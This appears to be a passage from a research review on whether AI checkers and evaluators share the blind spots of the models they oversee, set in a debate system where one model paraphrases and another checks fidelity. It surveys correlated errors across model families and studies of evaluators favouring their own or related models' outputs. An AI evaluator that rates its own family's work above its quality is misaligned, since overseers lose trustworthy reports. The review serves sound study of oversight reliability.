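In the 1,000-sentence example, A's difficulty is the chance that the rewriter distorts a given sentence, and B's is the chance that the checker would miss a distortion in it. Multiplying the two averages, 0.048 × 0.105, gives about 5 undetected distortions in 1,000 sentences. The covariance adds about 14 more, for the 19 that reach the judge.

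The fit with debate is inexact because the two programs read the same input, whereas the checker reads the rewriter's output. The example also assumes that, within each type of sentence, the rewriter's distortions are no harder to catch than the planted ones, and it treats all hedged sentences alike. Suppose instead that in half of the hedged sentences the rewriter distorts 50 per cent and the checker misses 90 per cent, while in the other half the figures are 10 and 30 per cent. The averages are still 30 and 60 per cent, but 25 distortions now get through instead of 19. Littlewood and colleagues expect this kind of hidden variation in most real systems, so an estimate of undetected errors that divides the items into a few classes and assumes independence within each will usually be too low.

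### When the covariance is negative

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the items that are hard for one system tend to be easy for the other. For example, a replacement checker that missed 11.5 per cent of distortions in plain sentences and only 1.5 per cent in hedged ones would get the same score on the developer's test, 10.5 per cent. But it would let through 2.5 of the rewriter's distortions, compared with 19 for the original checker and the 5 expected under independence.

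This possibility is the reason to choose different methods deliberately instead of hoping that separate teams will happen to differ. Airbus did so for the A320's flight-control software. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. But even if the covariance stays positive, reducing it means fewer joint failures, as long as the average failure rates stay the same.

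However, the average failure rates may change. A checker that missed half of all distortions, regardless of the sentence, would have no covariance with the rewriter but would still let 24 through, more than the original checker. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Tuning a rewriter and a checker on the same examples could have a similar effect.

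### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known test of independence is an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

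The programs were individually very reliable, with six never failing and the worst failing on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. A shared university doesn't explain this, because all the common faults found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

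Some programmers made the same mistake, such as checking only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Other faults looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but caused failures on the same inputs. The same could happen with a rewriter and a checker. The rewriter might write "shows" because the word is common in news prose, and the checker might miss the change because it mainly compares topics. Looking for a common cause would not reveal that both weaknesses affect the same paraphrases.

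Redundancy still helped. Single versions failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and groups of three that took a majority vote failed on about 40. Based on the individual failure rates, the groups would have failed on about 1 per million if the versions had failed independently. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were less reliable than some single versions.

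The experiment started a long argument. Algirdas Avizienis, who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen, criticised it, as did several of his former students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote the critics as objecting that the students who wrote the programs had followed no rigorous development method, that the testing was inadequate, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. The critics also cited their own six-version study, which had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before the acceptance tests.

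Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was a mistake, since different faults can cause failures on the same input, and that the six-version study had not tested independence. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs that had confirmed their result. John Kelly, one of the critics, had taken part in that study. A stricter process may remove more faults, as the critics argued, but that wouldn't show that the remaining failures were independent. Lyu, another of the original critics, later co-wrote *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005), which still described fault correlation as a debatable topic.

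In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification. Two or more of their 48 programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that voting among programs written by language models delivered 43 to 44 per cent of its expected benefit, and less than 30 per cent when one model wrote all the programs. The checker in the 1,000-sentence example provides 68 per cent of its expected protection, so the invented rates are not extreme, although voting on programs is a different task from checking a paraphrase.

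### Phi and the effective number of votes

Covariance is awkward for comparing pairs of models, because its size depends on how often each model errs. The phi coefficient adjusts for this. Score each item 1 if a model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two models' scores:

phi = covariance / √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

Here a and b are the two models' error rates, and the covariance is the rate at which both err on the same item, minus a × b. Phi is 0 if the errors overlap as much as they would by chance, negative if they overlap less, and 1 if the models err on exactly the same items.

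For the rewriter and checker in the example, phi is 0.21, which would usually count as a weak correlation. Yet nearly four times as many distortions reach the judge as would if the two models' errors were independent. When errors are rare, the overlap expected by chance is tiny, so a small excess can make the total several times larger. Phi also can't reach 1 here because the two error rates differ. If the checker still scored 10.5 per cent on planted errors but missed all of the rewriter's distortions, phi would be only 0.66. A low phi is therefore weak reassurance unless the developer also knows how many of the rewriter's distortions get through.

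Phi is also used to work out how much a panel of evaluators is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies a formula from survey statistics to panels of language models. For k evaluators:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean phi)

Five checkers with a mean phi of 0.4 have 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.4), or about 1.9 effective votes. Ten would have 2.2, and adding more similar checkers could never raise the total above 1 / 0.4, or 2.5. Kohli's panel of nine models had 2.2. The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated, but a method without this assumption gave almost the same result for that panel.

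The effective number of votes measures how much the checkers' errors overlap with one another, not with the rewriter's. Five identical copies of a checker that always detects a missing hedge count as only one effective vote, but they would protect hedged sentences better than a varied panel whose members usually miss such changes.

### Why shared misses do more harm than scattered ones

Suppose two systems each let 19 distortions per 1,000 sentences reach the judge. In the first, the distortions are of many kinds and fall on sentences at random. In the second, as in the example, 18 of the 19 are in hedged sentences, and most make a claim firmer. The second system is worse for the judge because random distortions partly cancel out over many debates, while distortions of one kind keep biasing the judge in the same direction.

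An important claim usually comes up several times in a debate, in the opening statement and again in the rebuttals. At the example's rates, a hedged sentence has an 18 per cent chance of reaching the judge distorted. If a debater makes a hedged claim in four turns, and the chance of distortion is independent each time, there is a 55 per cent chance that the judge sees at least one distorted version. If the distortions were spread evenly over all sentences, the chance would be 7 per cent.

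Independent errors are also less harmful, because the judge may notice them. If the rewriter changes "suggests" to "shows" in only one turn, the judge may see that it doesn't match the others. But when the rewriter and checker share a blind spot, the judge may read "shows" every time and have no reason to suspect that the debater was more cautious.

The distortions can also fall mainly on one debater. Suppose each debater writes 500 of the 1,000 sentences, but one writes 80 of the 100 hedged ones. About 15 distortions will reach the judge in that debater's arguments and about 4 in the opponent's. If the judge penalises the firmer claims as exaggerated, training gives debaters a reason to stop hedging, because unhedged sentences get through the system almost unchanged.

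## Do models from different families make the same mistakes?

In most published tests, models from different families make many of the same mistakes, and the errors of two developers' models often overlap about as much as those of two models from one developer. Using a checker from a different developer, for example having GPT rewrite and Claude check, therefore may not prevent the checker from sharing the rewriter's errors.

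### Nine models on an entailment test

The evidence closest to fidelity checking comes from Kohli, who tested a panel of nine models from seven families (two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek). The nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, each model read a pair of sentences and decided whether the first entailed the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A fidelity checker makes the same kind of decision about a debater's sentence and its paraphrase. On a third dataset, AlphaNLI, the models chose the more plausible of two hypotheses.

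Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when its answer differed from the most common human label.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean phi between models | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes from nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote (%) | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 |
| Accuracy expected if errors were independent (%) | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 |
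| Accuracy of the best single model (%) | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 |

The expected accuracy comes from a simulation in which each model keeps its own pattern of errors but errs independently of the others.

On MNLI, the main dataset, the models were wrong on 28 to 36 per cent of items. At those rates, a mean phi of 0.391 implies that when one model got an item wrong, another was also wrong about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent over all items. All nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1 per cent), but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected under independence. Agreement among nine checkers would therefore be much weaker evidence that a paraphrase is faithful than agreement among nine independent ones.

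The stable methods that Kohli tried for combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the lost accuracy, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights. For six of the nine models, removing just that one made the panel slightly more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

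Kohli also reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and added randomness to the models' output, but the panel stayed at about 2.2 effective votes each time. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before it answers, made the models more alike on this dataset. It raised the mean phi to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent. Requiring a checker to explain its decision may therefore not make it more independent.

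Few of the errors that all nine models shared would let a distorted paraphrase into a debate. A checker that accepts only entailed paraphrases misses a distortion when it wrongly answers "entailment", and the panel did so on at most seven of the 51 items that every model got wrong. On 23 others, it rejected a true entailment, which would be a false alarm. On the remaining 21, it confused a contradiction with a neutral pair, and a checker would reject the paraphrase in either case.

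That is mildly reassuring, but a paraphrase is usually much closer to its original than the second sentence of an MNLI pair is to the first. When two texts differ by one deleted hedge, a model is more likely to err by treating them as equivalent.

### Are the shared errors really errors?

The most common human label is not always correct. If 40 people out of 100 choose one label and 35 choose another, a model that chooses the second label may have interpreted the sentence differently. If all nine models choose it, they may share a reasonable interpretation, even though the result looks like a shared mistake. Kohli's sampling makes this concern more serious because it took equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement among the human annotators.

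Ambiguity explains many of the items that every model got wrong. Of these 51 items, 36 came from the third of the sample on which annotators disagreed most, and on 22 no label got at least half of the annotators' votes. On average, 35 per cent of annotators had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer.

Ambiguity explains much less of the correlation as a whole. On the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, which corresponds to a mean phi of about 0.30. Kohli also shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which keeps only the correlation that ambiguity produces. The mean phi fell from 0.391 to 0.060. The models' errors were no more independent on RewardBench, a test with fixed correct answers in which a model picks the better of two responses to a prompt. There the mean phi was 0.440, and the nine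 models had 2.0 effective votes.

To address the same worry, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, randomly reversed up to 10 per cent of the reference answers for a panel of smaller models. The mean correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. They acknowledge that reference answers that are wrong in a consistent direction could distort the estimate more.

Ambiguous sentences would still cause problems in a debate, even if the models' reading of them were defensible. If a debater writes "patients under 40" to mean those patients on average, and both the rewriter and the checker take it to mean every such patient, the judge will read a stronger claim than the debater made.

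### How much the family matters

Kohli's panel contained two pairs of models from the same family. Phi was 0.437 for the OpenAI pair and 0.435 for the Meta pair, on average only 0.047 higher than the mean of 0.389 for pairs from different families. The difference was larger on RewardBench, at 0.109, but two pairs are too few to estimate the effect of family well.

The variation among cross-family pairs was much larger. The three most correlated pairs on the panel each combined models from different families: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), GPT-4o with Claude (0.588), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.564). The least correlated pair, Gemini with Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had a phi of 0.161. Keeping only the best model from each family left seven models with 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

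*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared far more pairs of models. It used the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face and 71 on another, Stanford's Helm. Its main measure, unlike phi, is how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

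Kim and colleagues then used regression to find out why some pairs agreed more than others. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement and a shared base architecture with 7.6, while accuracy mattered less. On Helm, a shared developer was associated with only 2.2 points more agreement, and an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy with about 5.5. Family may have mattered more on Hugging Face because the models there are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and adapt them, and many are probably variants of the same few base models.

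They also tried using one model's answers as the key for grading the others, as a developer without human labels might. Each evaluator overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models. The overrating was often greatest for models from the evaluator's own company. A weak fidelity checker could likewise accept distortions it would have made itself and reject careful paraphrases that it misreads.

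Two unrelated models will often choose the same wrong answer if it looks plausible to anybody who doesn't know the subject, so comparisons of their errors need a baseline that accounts for this. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, built one by measuring how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still shared wrong answers more often than this baseline predicted. Tieman and Markou also used a compression program to measure how much structure two models' ordinary writing had in common. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess agreement averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike. Even the least similar pairs did not make errors independently, although part of the excess may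 come from questions that were hard for every model.

Family seems to matter more among models that answer questions about images. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 such models and found a clear difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. The table shows this result alongside two text-based tests. The middle row covers six recent commercial models, three from Google's Gemini family.

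| Test | Mean error correlation, same family | Mean error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: entailment (MNLI) | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues: better of two responses | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| *Hidden Clones*: questions about images | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Two models that make similar errors on one task may not do so on another. Claude and Gemini had the most correlated errors of any pair on Kohli's entailment items. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which compared how far models' answers deviated from a standard of fidelity on 62 tasks, found a correlation of only 0.12 between the two, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90 with one another. A designer who relied on the second result to choose Claude and Gemini as rewriter and checker would be choosing the pair that shared the most errors on the entailment test.

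### Newer and stronger models

The models that Kim and colleagues studied are now old, with some from the Llama 3 generation, and newer models could be either more varied or more alike. Hossain and colleagues tested three much more recent models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5. On 400 RewardBench items, the three were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56 (95 per cent interval 0.42 to 0.68). At these error rates, that correlation means that a second model was wrong on roughly 60 per cent of the items that the first got wrong. The three models' votes were together equivalent to 1.4 independent votes.

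The errors of five small open-weight models, tested on the same items in the same format, had a mean correlation of only 0.20. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding, which Goel and others reported independently, that more accurate models make more similar errors. One possible reason is that a weak model gets many items wrong more or less by guessing, and guesses match no more often than chance. Even two copies of a small Qwen model that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning had error correlations of only 0.36 to 0.39. A strong model rarely needs to guess, so a larger share of its errors may be systematic.

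The commercial models' errors were barely correlated with the small models' errors, with an average phi of 0.07. The difference in error rates partly explains this, because phi cannot exceed about 0.41 when one model errs on 8 per cent of items and another on 34 per cent. But 0.07 is low even compared with that maximum, which suggests that the commercial models failed on items that were not especially difficult for the small ones.

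In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports the highest figure for commercial models on judgement tasks, a mean error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. This figure isn't comparable with the others because Spiro calculated each model's error as its probability minus the outcome (0 or 1). The outcome is the same for every model, so subtracting it raises the correlation even when the forecasts are unrelated.

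Repeated answers from one model are even less independent than answers from two different models, so a checker that accepts a paraphrase ten times in a row may be repeating the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered difficult science questions 50 times each. For GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time on questions where at least 80 per cent of its answers agreed. In a smaller exploratory comparison, GPT models and two of three Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

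### Why unrelated models share errors

The most common explanation for shared errors is that developers train their models on much of the same public text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked models from four families about 300 writing systems and found that they all departed from the expected answers in nearly the same directions. The paper attributes this to the web text that all four learned from, arguing that the families have almost nothing else in common. This goes too far, because the models also share a basic architecture and similar training on human feedback, and Spiro lists both as possible causes.

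Spiro's data also hint that the errors come from human writing. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' biases already varied by subject much as the models' did, with a correlation of 0.87. But the comparison covers only five subject areas, and the correlation falls slightly short of statistical significance.

A single misunderstanding can make several models fail together if they have all learned it. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini 3 models estimated how strongly each variable in a dataset would affect an outcome. Their errors correlated at 0.96 to 0.99, and the two Gemini models' errors were only slightly more similar to each other than to Claude's. This was partly because the models mixed up a variable's overall association with the outcome and its effect when the other variables are held fixed. Removing that component lowered the correlations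 on the real datasets, but not on an artificial one designed as a stress test. Similarly, if the rewriter and the checker both treated "suggests" and "shows" as interchangeable, the checker would miss a paraphrase that swapped them.

Distillation, training one model on another's output, could pass such habits between companies. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model, text-unicorn, and a model from the company Writer, Palmyra X V3, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Either distillation or a common base model would explain the match, but none of these studies tests distillation directly. A debate system that takes its rewriter and checker from different companies could still end up with two versions of nearly the same model.

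The later stages of training may also lead models to make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested one version of this idea by fine-tuning three small models with reinforcement learning to choose between responses. The mean error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The training lasted only 100 steps on about 200 examples, so the result is weak evidence about the far longer training that commercial models receive.

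The remaining explanation is that some items are harder than others. In Eckhardt and Lee's model of software faults, this alone makes separately written programs fail together. If difficulty accounted for most of the overlap in language models' errors, a checker from another family would struggle with the same paraphrases whatever its training. Kohli tried to measure the effect by sorting items by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty explained 6.8 per cent of the accuracy the panel lost on MNLI when items were sorted into three levels, and 13.5 per cent with ten levels. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how well the small models performed. Adjusting for it left the correlation among the commercial models at 0.47 on RewardBench and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on a second dataset.

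Both tests probably understate the role of difficulty, since the questions that are hard for people or small models may differ from those that are hard for the largest models. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small Llama model. The little that remained was linked to that model and to two pairs of near-duplicates. This is roughly what we would expect if some questions were hard for every model and the models shared few more specific weaknesses.

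Difficulty and shared training can be parts of the same explanation, though. A careful human reader can easily spot a deleted "may". If models have trouble detecting it, the reason is presumably how they were trained, and the sentence is difficult only for systems trained that way. The practical question for someone choosing a checker is whether any available model handles these sentences easily.

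### Rewriting and checking are different tasks

All of these studies measured how errors correlate between models doing the same task. None of them measured whether a checker is more likely to miss distortions in the sentences that the rewriter is more likely to distort, which is the correlation that matters when there is only one checker.

Even a checker from the rewriter's own family could catch many of its errors if models find it easier to recognise a mistake than to avoid making it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to open-weight models from four families, then tested whether the models could state each fact and whether they could tell if a proposed statement of it was correct. Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated material, the ability to produce the facts collapsed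 faster than the ability to recognise them. If paraphrasing works similarly, a model might carelessly change a sentence's meaning while rewriting it, yet notice the change when asked to compare the two versions.

In the same experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced some of the facts with new versions and trained the models on those. The models then produced only the new answer, but when asked to check, they accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A fidelity checker with a similar weakness would accept "may reduce" and "reduces" as equally good versions of the debater's claim. But recalling a fact is a different skill from comparing two sentences, so neither result settles what a checker would do.

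In the 1,000-sentence example, the rewriter made 48 distortions, and with a phi of 0.21, 19 of them reached the judge. If the error rates stayed the same but phi took the values that Kohli found between evaluator models, about 16 distortions would get through at the lowest value for any pair (0.161) and 31 at the panel's average (0.391). At the value for Claude and Gemini (0.603), 45 would get through, which would make the checker almost useless. The true correlation between a rewriter's distortions and a checker's misses is unknown and could fall anywhere in this range or outside it.

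## Do checkers go easier on text from their own family?

A checker that can't tell "may reduce" from "reduces" will miss that change no matter which model wrote the paraphrase. A checker with family bias can notice the change, but might reject it in a paraphrase by another company's model and accept it from a related model, because it scores its own family's text higher than the quality warrants. This can happen without any cooperation between the rewriter and checker. Stricter instructions might make a biased checker less lenient, but they won't help one that can't tell the two phrases apart.

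### Self-recognition or familiar wording?

A model's tendency to favour its own output is called self-preference. Much of the research on it builds on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), in which models evaluated summaries of news articles. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) offered the simpler explanation that models favour text to which they assign a high probability. A language model writes by choosing words it rates as probable, so a model that rewards probable text will tend to reward its own, even if it cannot identify the author. It will also tend to reward text from other models that write similarly.

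If this is right, hiding the rewriter's identity from the checker won't remove the bias. The bias could also be hard to separate from a shared blind spot. Suppose a rewriter changes "suggests" to "shows" because "shows" is more usual in that kind of sentence. "Shows" would probably be the more usual word for a checker from the same family too, so the checker might be more likely to accept the change.

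### Separating bias from quality

An evaluator model that gives its own family high scores may simply be right about the quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to allow for this. They had nine Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral models respond to 596 prompts, some of which asked for summaries. Three people rated each of the 5,364 responses on six qualities, and the nine models rated them too. The researchers then fitted a regression that, apart from an adjustment for the quality being rated, has this form:

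evaluator's score = leniency + (sensitivity × human score) + self-bias + family bias + error

Each evaluator has its own leniency and sensitivity. The self-bias term applies only when the evaluator wrote the response, and the family term applies only when another model from its family wrote it.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses higher than the human ratings justified. GPT and Claude models also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral models did not. The effects were small. Self-bias was about as large as the 0.02-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.

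One of the six qualities, faithfulness, measures whether a response reflects the input without adding unrelated information, which is close to what a fidelity checker assesses. For this quality, Spiliopoulou and colleagues describe only how models rated their own text, and the results vary by model. Mistral Large favoured itself more on faithfulness than on other qualities. Llama 3 8B marked its own responses down, although the human raters saw little difference between models. A checker that did the same would raise false alarms instead of missing errors.

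Most models also showed less self-bias on summaries than on open-ended questions. This is encouraging, because a summary, like a paraphrase, can be compared with a source. But the summarisation datasets were older, and the models may have seen them in training. The human ratings are also an imperfect standard, since chance-corrected agreement between raters averaged only 0.28.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used a different method, testing whether a family's text does better with an evaluator from that family than with evaluators from other families. Models from four open-weight families answered 194 prompts, and an evaluator from each family chose between every pair of answers, seeing each pair in both orders. No evaluator saw its own answers, but each saw answers from another model in its family. The table shows the average share of the vote each family's answers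 received, with ties counted as half.

| Answers from | Share from own family's evaluator (%) | Share from the other three evaluators (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |

All four families benefited from having a related evaluator, by 6.7 points on average. A cruder measure, which compares how an evaluator treats its own family with how it treats the others, gives a bias of 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi. That gap is mostly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's were the worst.

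The bias remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human preferences, although their two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. The average may be too low, because evaluators reversed their choice in 55.4 per cent of cases when the order of the answers changed, and the researchers counted these reversals as ties. The bias was 21.1 points among the comparisons where the choice was stable, but this figure is not a reliable correction because some evaluators were much more stable than others and so count for more in it. Awuni and colleagues also cite *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) as finding same-family preference when evaluators grade against a rubric.

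Awuni and colleagues also tested whether evaluators favour relatives' answers because they find the text more probable. Evaluators assigned each token (a word or part of a word) about twice as high a probability in a relative's answers as in answers from other families. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated effect of family fell by 61 per cent. A general measure of similarity in style and content had no predictive value. They caution that this does not show that predictability causes 61 per cent of the effect, since something else could make an answer both more predictable and more highly rated. Testing for causation would require an experiment that changes how predictable a text is while holding its quality fixed.

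### Models that answer alike

Two models can resemble each other without coming from the same family. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked whether evaluators give higher scores to models whose answers to questions are similar to their own. They needed a measure of similarity that does not treat two models as alike merely because both are accurate.

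They started from an older measure, error consistency. Count how often two models are either both right or both wrong, and call this the observed agreement. If their errors were independent, two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 82 per cent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Error consistency subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that could remain:

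error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This treats two models as agreeing when they are both wrong, even if they chose different wrong answers. It also ignores how confident they were. Goel and colleagues' measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA, keeps the same overall formula but redefines both kinds of agreement for multiple-choice questions:

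observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

chance agreement = p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁) × (1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, and the sum runs over all n options. The terms p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option. CAPA is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and it can't exceed 1. Suppose two models are each right on 60 per cent of four-option questions and always give their chosen option a probability of 1. Their chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3, or about 0.41. If they give the same answer on 65 per cent of questions, CAPA is (0.65 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.40.

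CAPA's first improvement makes no difference for a fidelity checker. An accept-or-reject verdict can be wrong in only one way, so two checkers that are both wrong about a sentence must have given the same verdict. If the checkers report no probabilities, CAPA is the same as error consistency. Error consistency equals phi when the two checkers have the same error rate, and is closer to zero than phi when their error rates differ. In the 1,000-sentence example, error consistency is 0.19 and phi is 0.21.

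Goel and colleagues used 8,707 difficult questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Each model answered them twice, once by choosing from the options and once in its own words. From the multiple-choice answers, the researchers measured each model's accuracy and its similarity to each evaluator. Nine evaluators then marked the written answers of 39 models as correct or incorrect, without seeing the right answer.

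All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51 per cent to Qwen2.5-7B's 41 per cent.

Models similar to an evaluator might score well because they are more accurate, so Goel and colleagues calculated partial correlations between similarity and score, which remove the part of the relationship that accuracy explains. These were 0.35 to 0.45 for the four largest evaluators and 0.60 to 0.65 for the other five. Squaring them shows that similarity accounts for about 12 to 42 per cent of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained.

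This is weaker evidence of favouritism than it seems. An evaluator without the right answer will accept a wrong answer it would have given itself, as in Kim and colleagues' grading test, even if it has no preference for familiar text. Controlling for accuracy doesn't remove this effect, because two equally accurate models can share different numbers of errors with the evaluator.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Upgrading both the rewriter and the checker could therefore reduce each model's errors while making the remaining ones harder to catch. The lower partial correlations for large evaluators may partly offset this, but the study didn't test models on paraphrases.

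### How much of the preference do models earn?

Several studies suggest that models favour their own work partly because it is good. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared models' choices with the majority verdict of three other models. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3 per cent of the time. That was more often than the Llama model preferred Qwen's answers (50 per cent) but less often than the three outside models did (54.5 per cent), so by their standard Qwen underrated its own answers.

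Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where they could check the answers objectively. They had 11 models choose between their own answers and those of seven others. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem that only one of the two models had solved, it was right about 97 per cent of the time.

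When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, the same model still chose its own 86 per cent of the time in mathematics and 73 per cent on factual questions. Larger models generally made fewer errors but were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong. This may explain why Chen, Wang and colleagues found less bias in larger models overall. A low average bias is not enough for a checker, because the cases that matter are those where the rewriter has made an error.

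A model that prefers its own wrong answer may be failing to see the error rather than favouring itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. In cases where an evaluator's own answer was worse than a competitor's, they replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model and repeated the comparison. If the evaluator is simply bad at the question, it should favour the substitute about as often as it favoured its own answer, so they count only the extra preference for its own answer as self-preference.

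On average, 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference also appeared with the substitutes. The results varied widely by model and task, as this selection shows.

| Evaluator and task | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer (%) | Excess over another model's equally unsuccessful answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 49.2 | −17.8 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2 | −22.8 |
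| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6 | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, factual questions | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4 | 23.3 |

In a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 was less likely to choose an inferior summary if it had written it than if another model had, which is the opposite of self-preference. This result is limited because GPT-5, a newer model from the same company, decided which summaries were inferior, and there were only 59 of them in the CNN set and 104 in the other.

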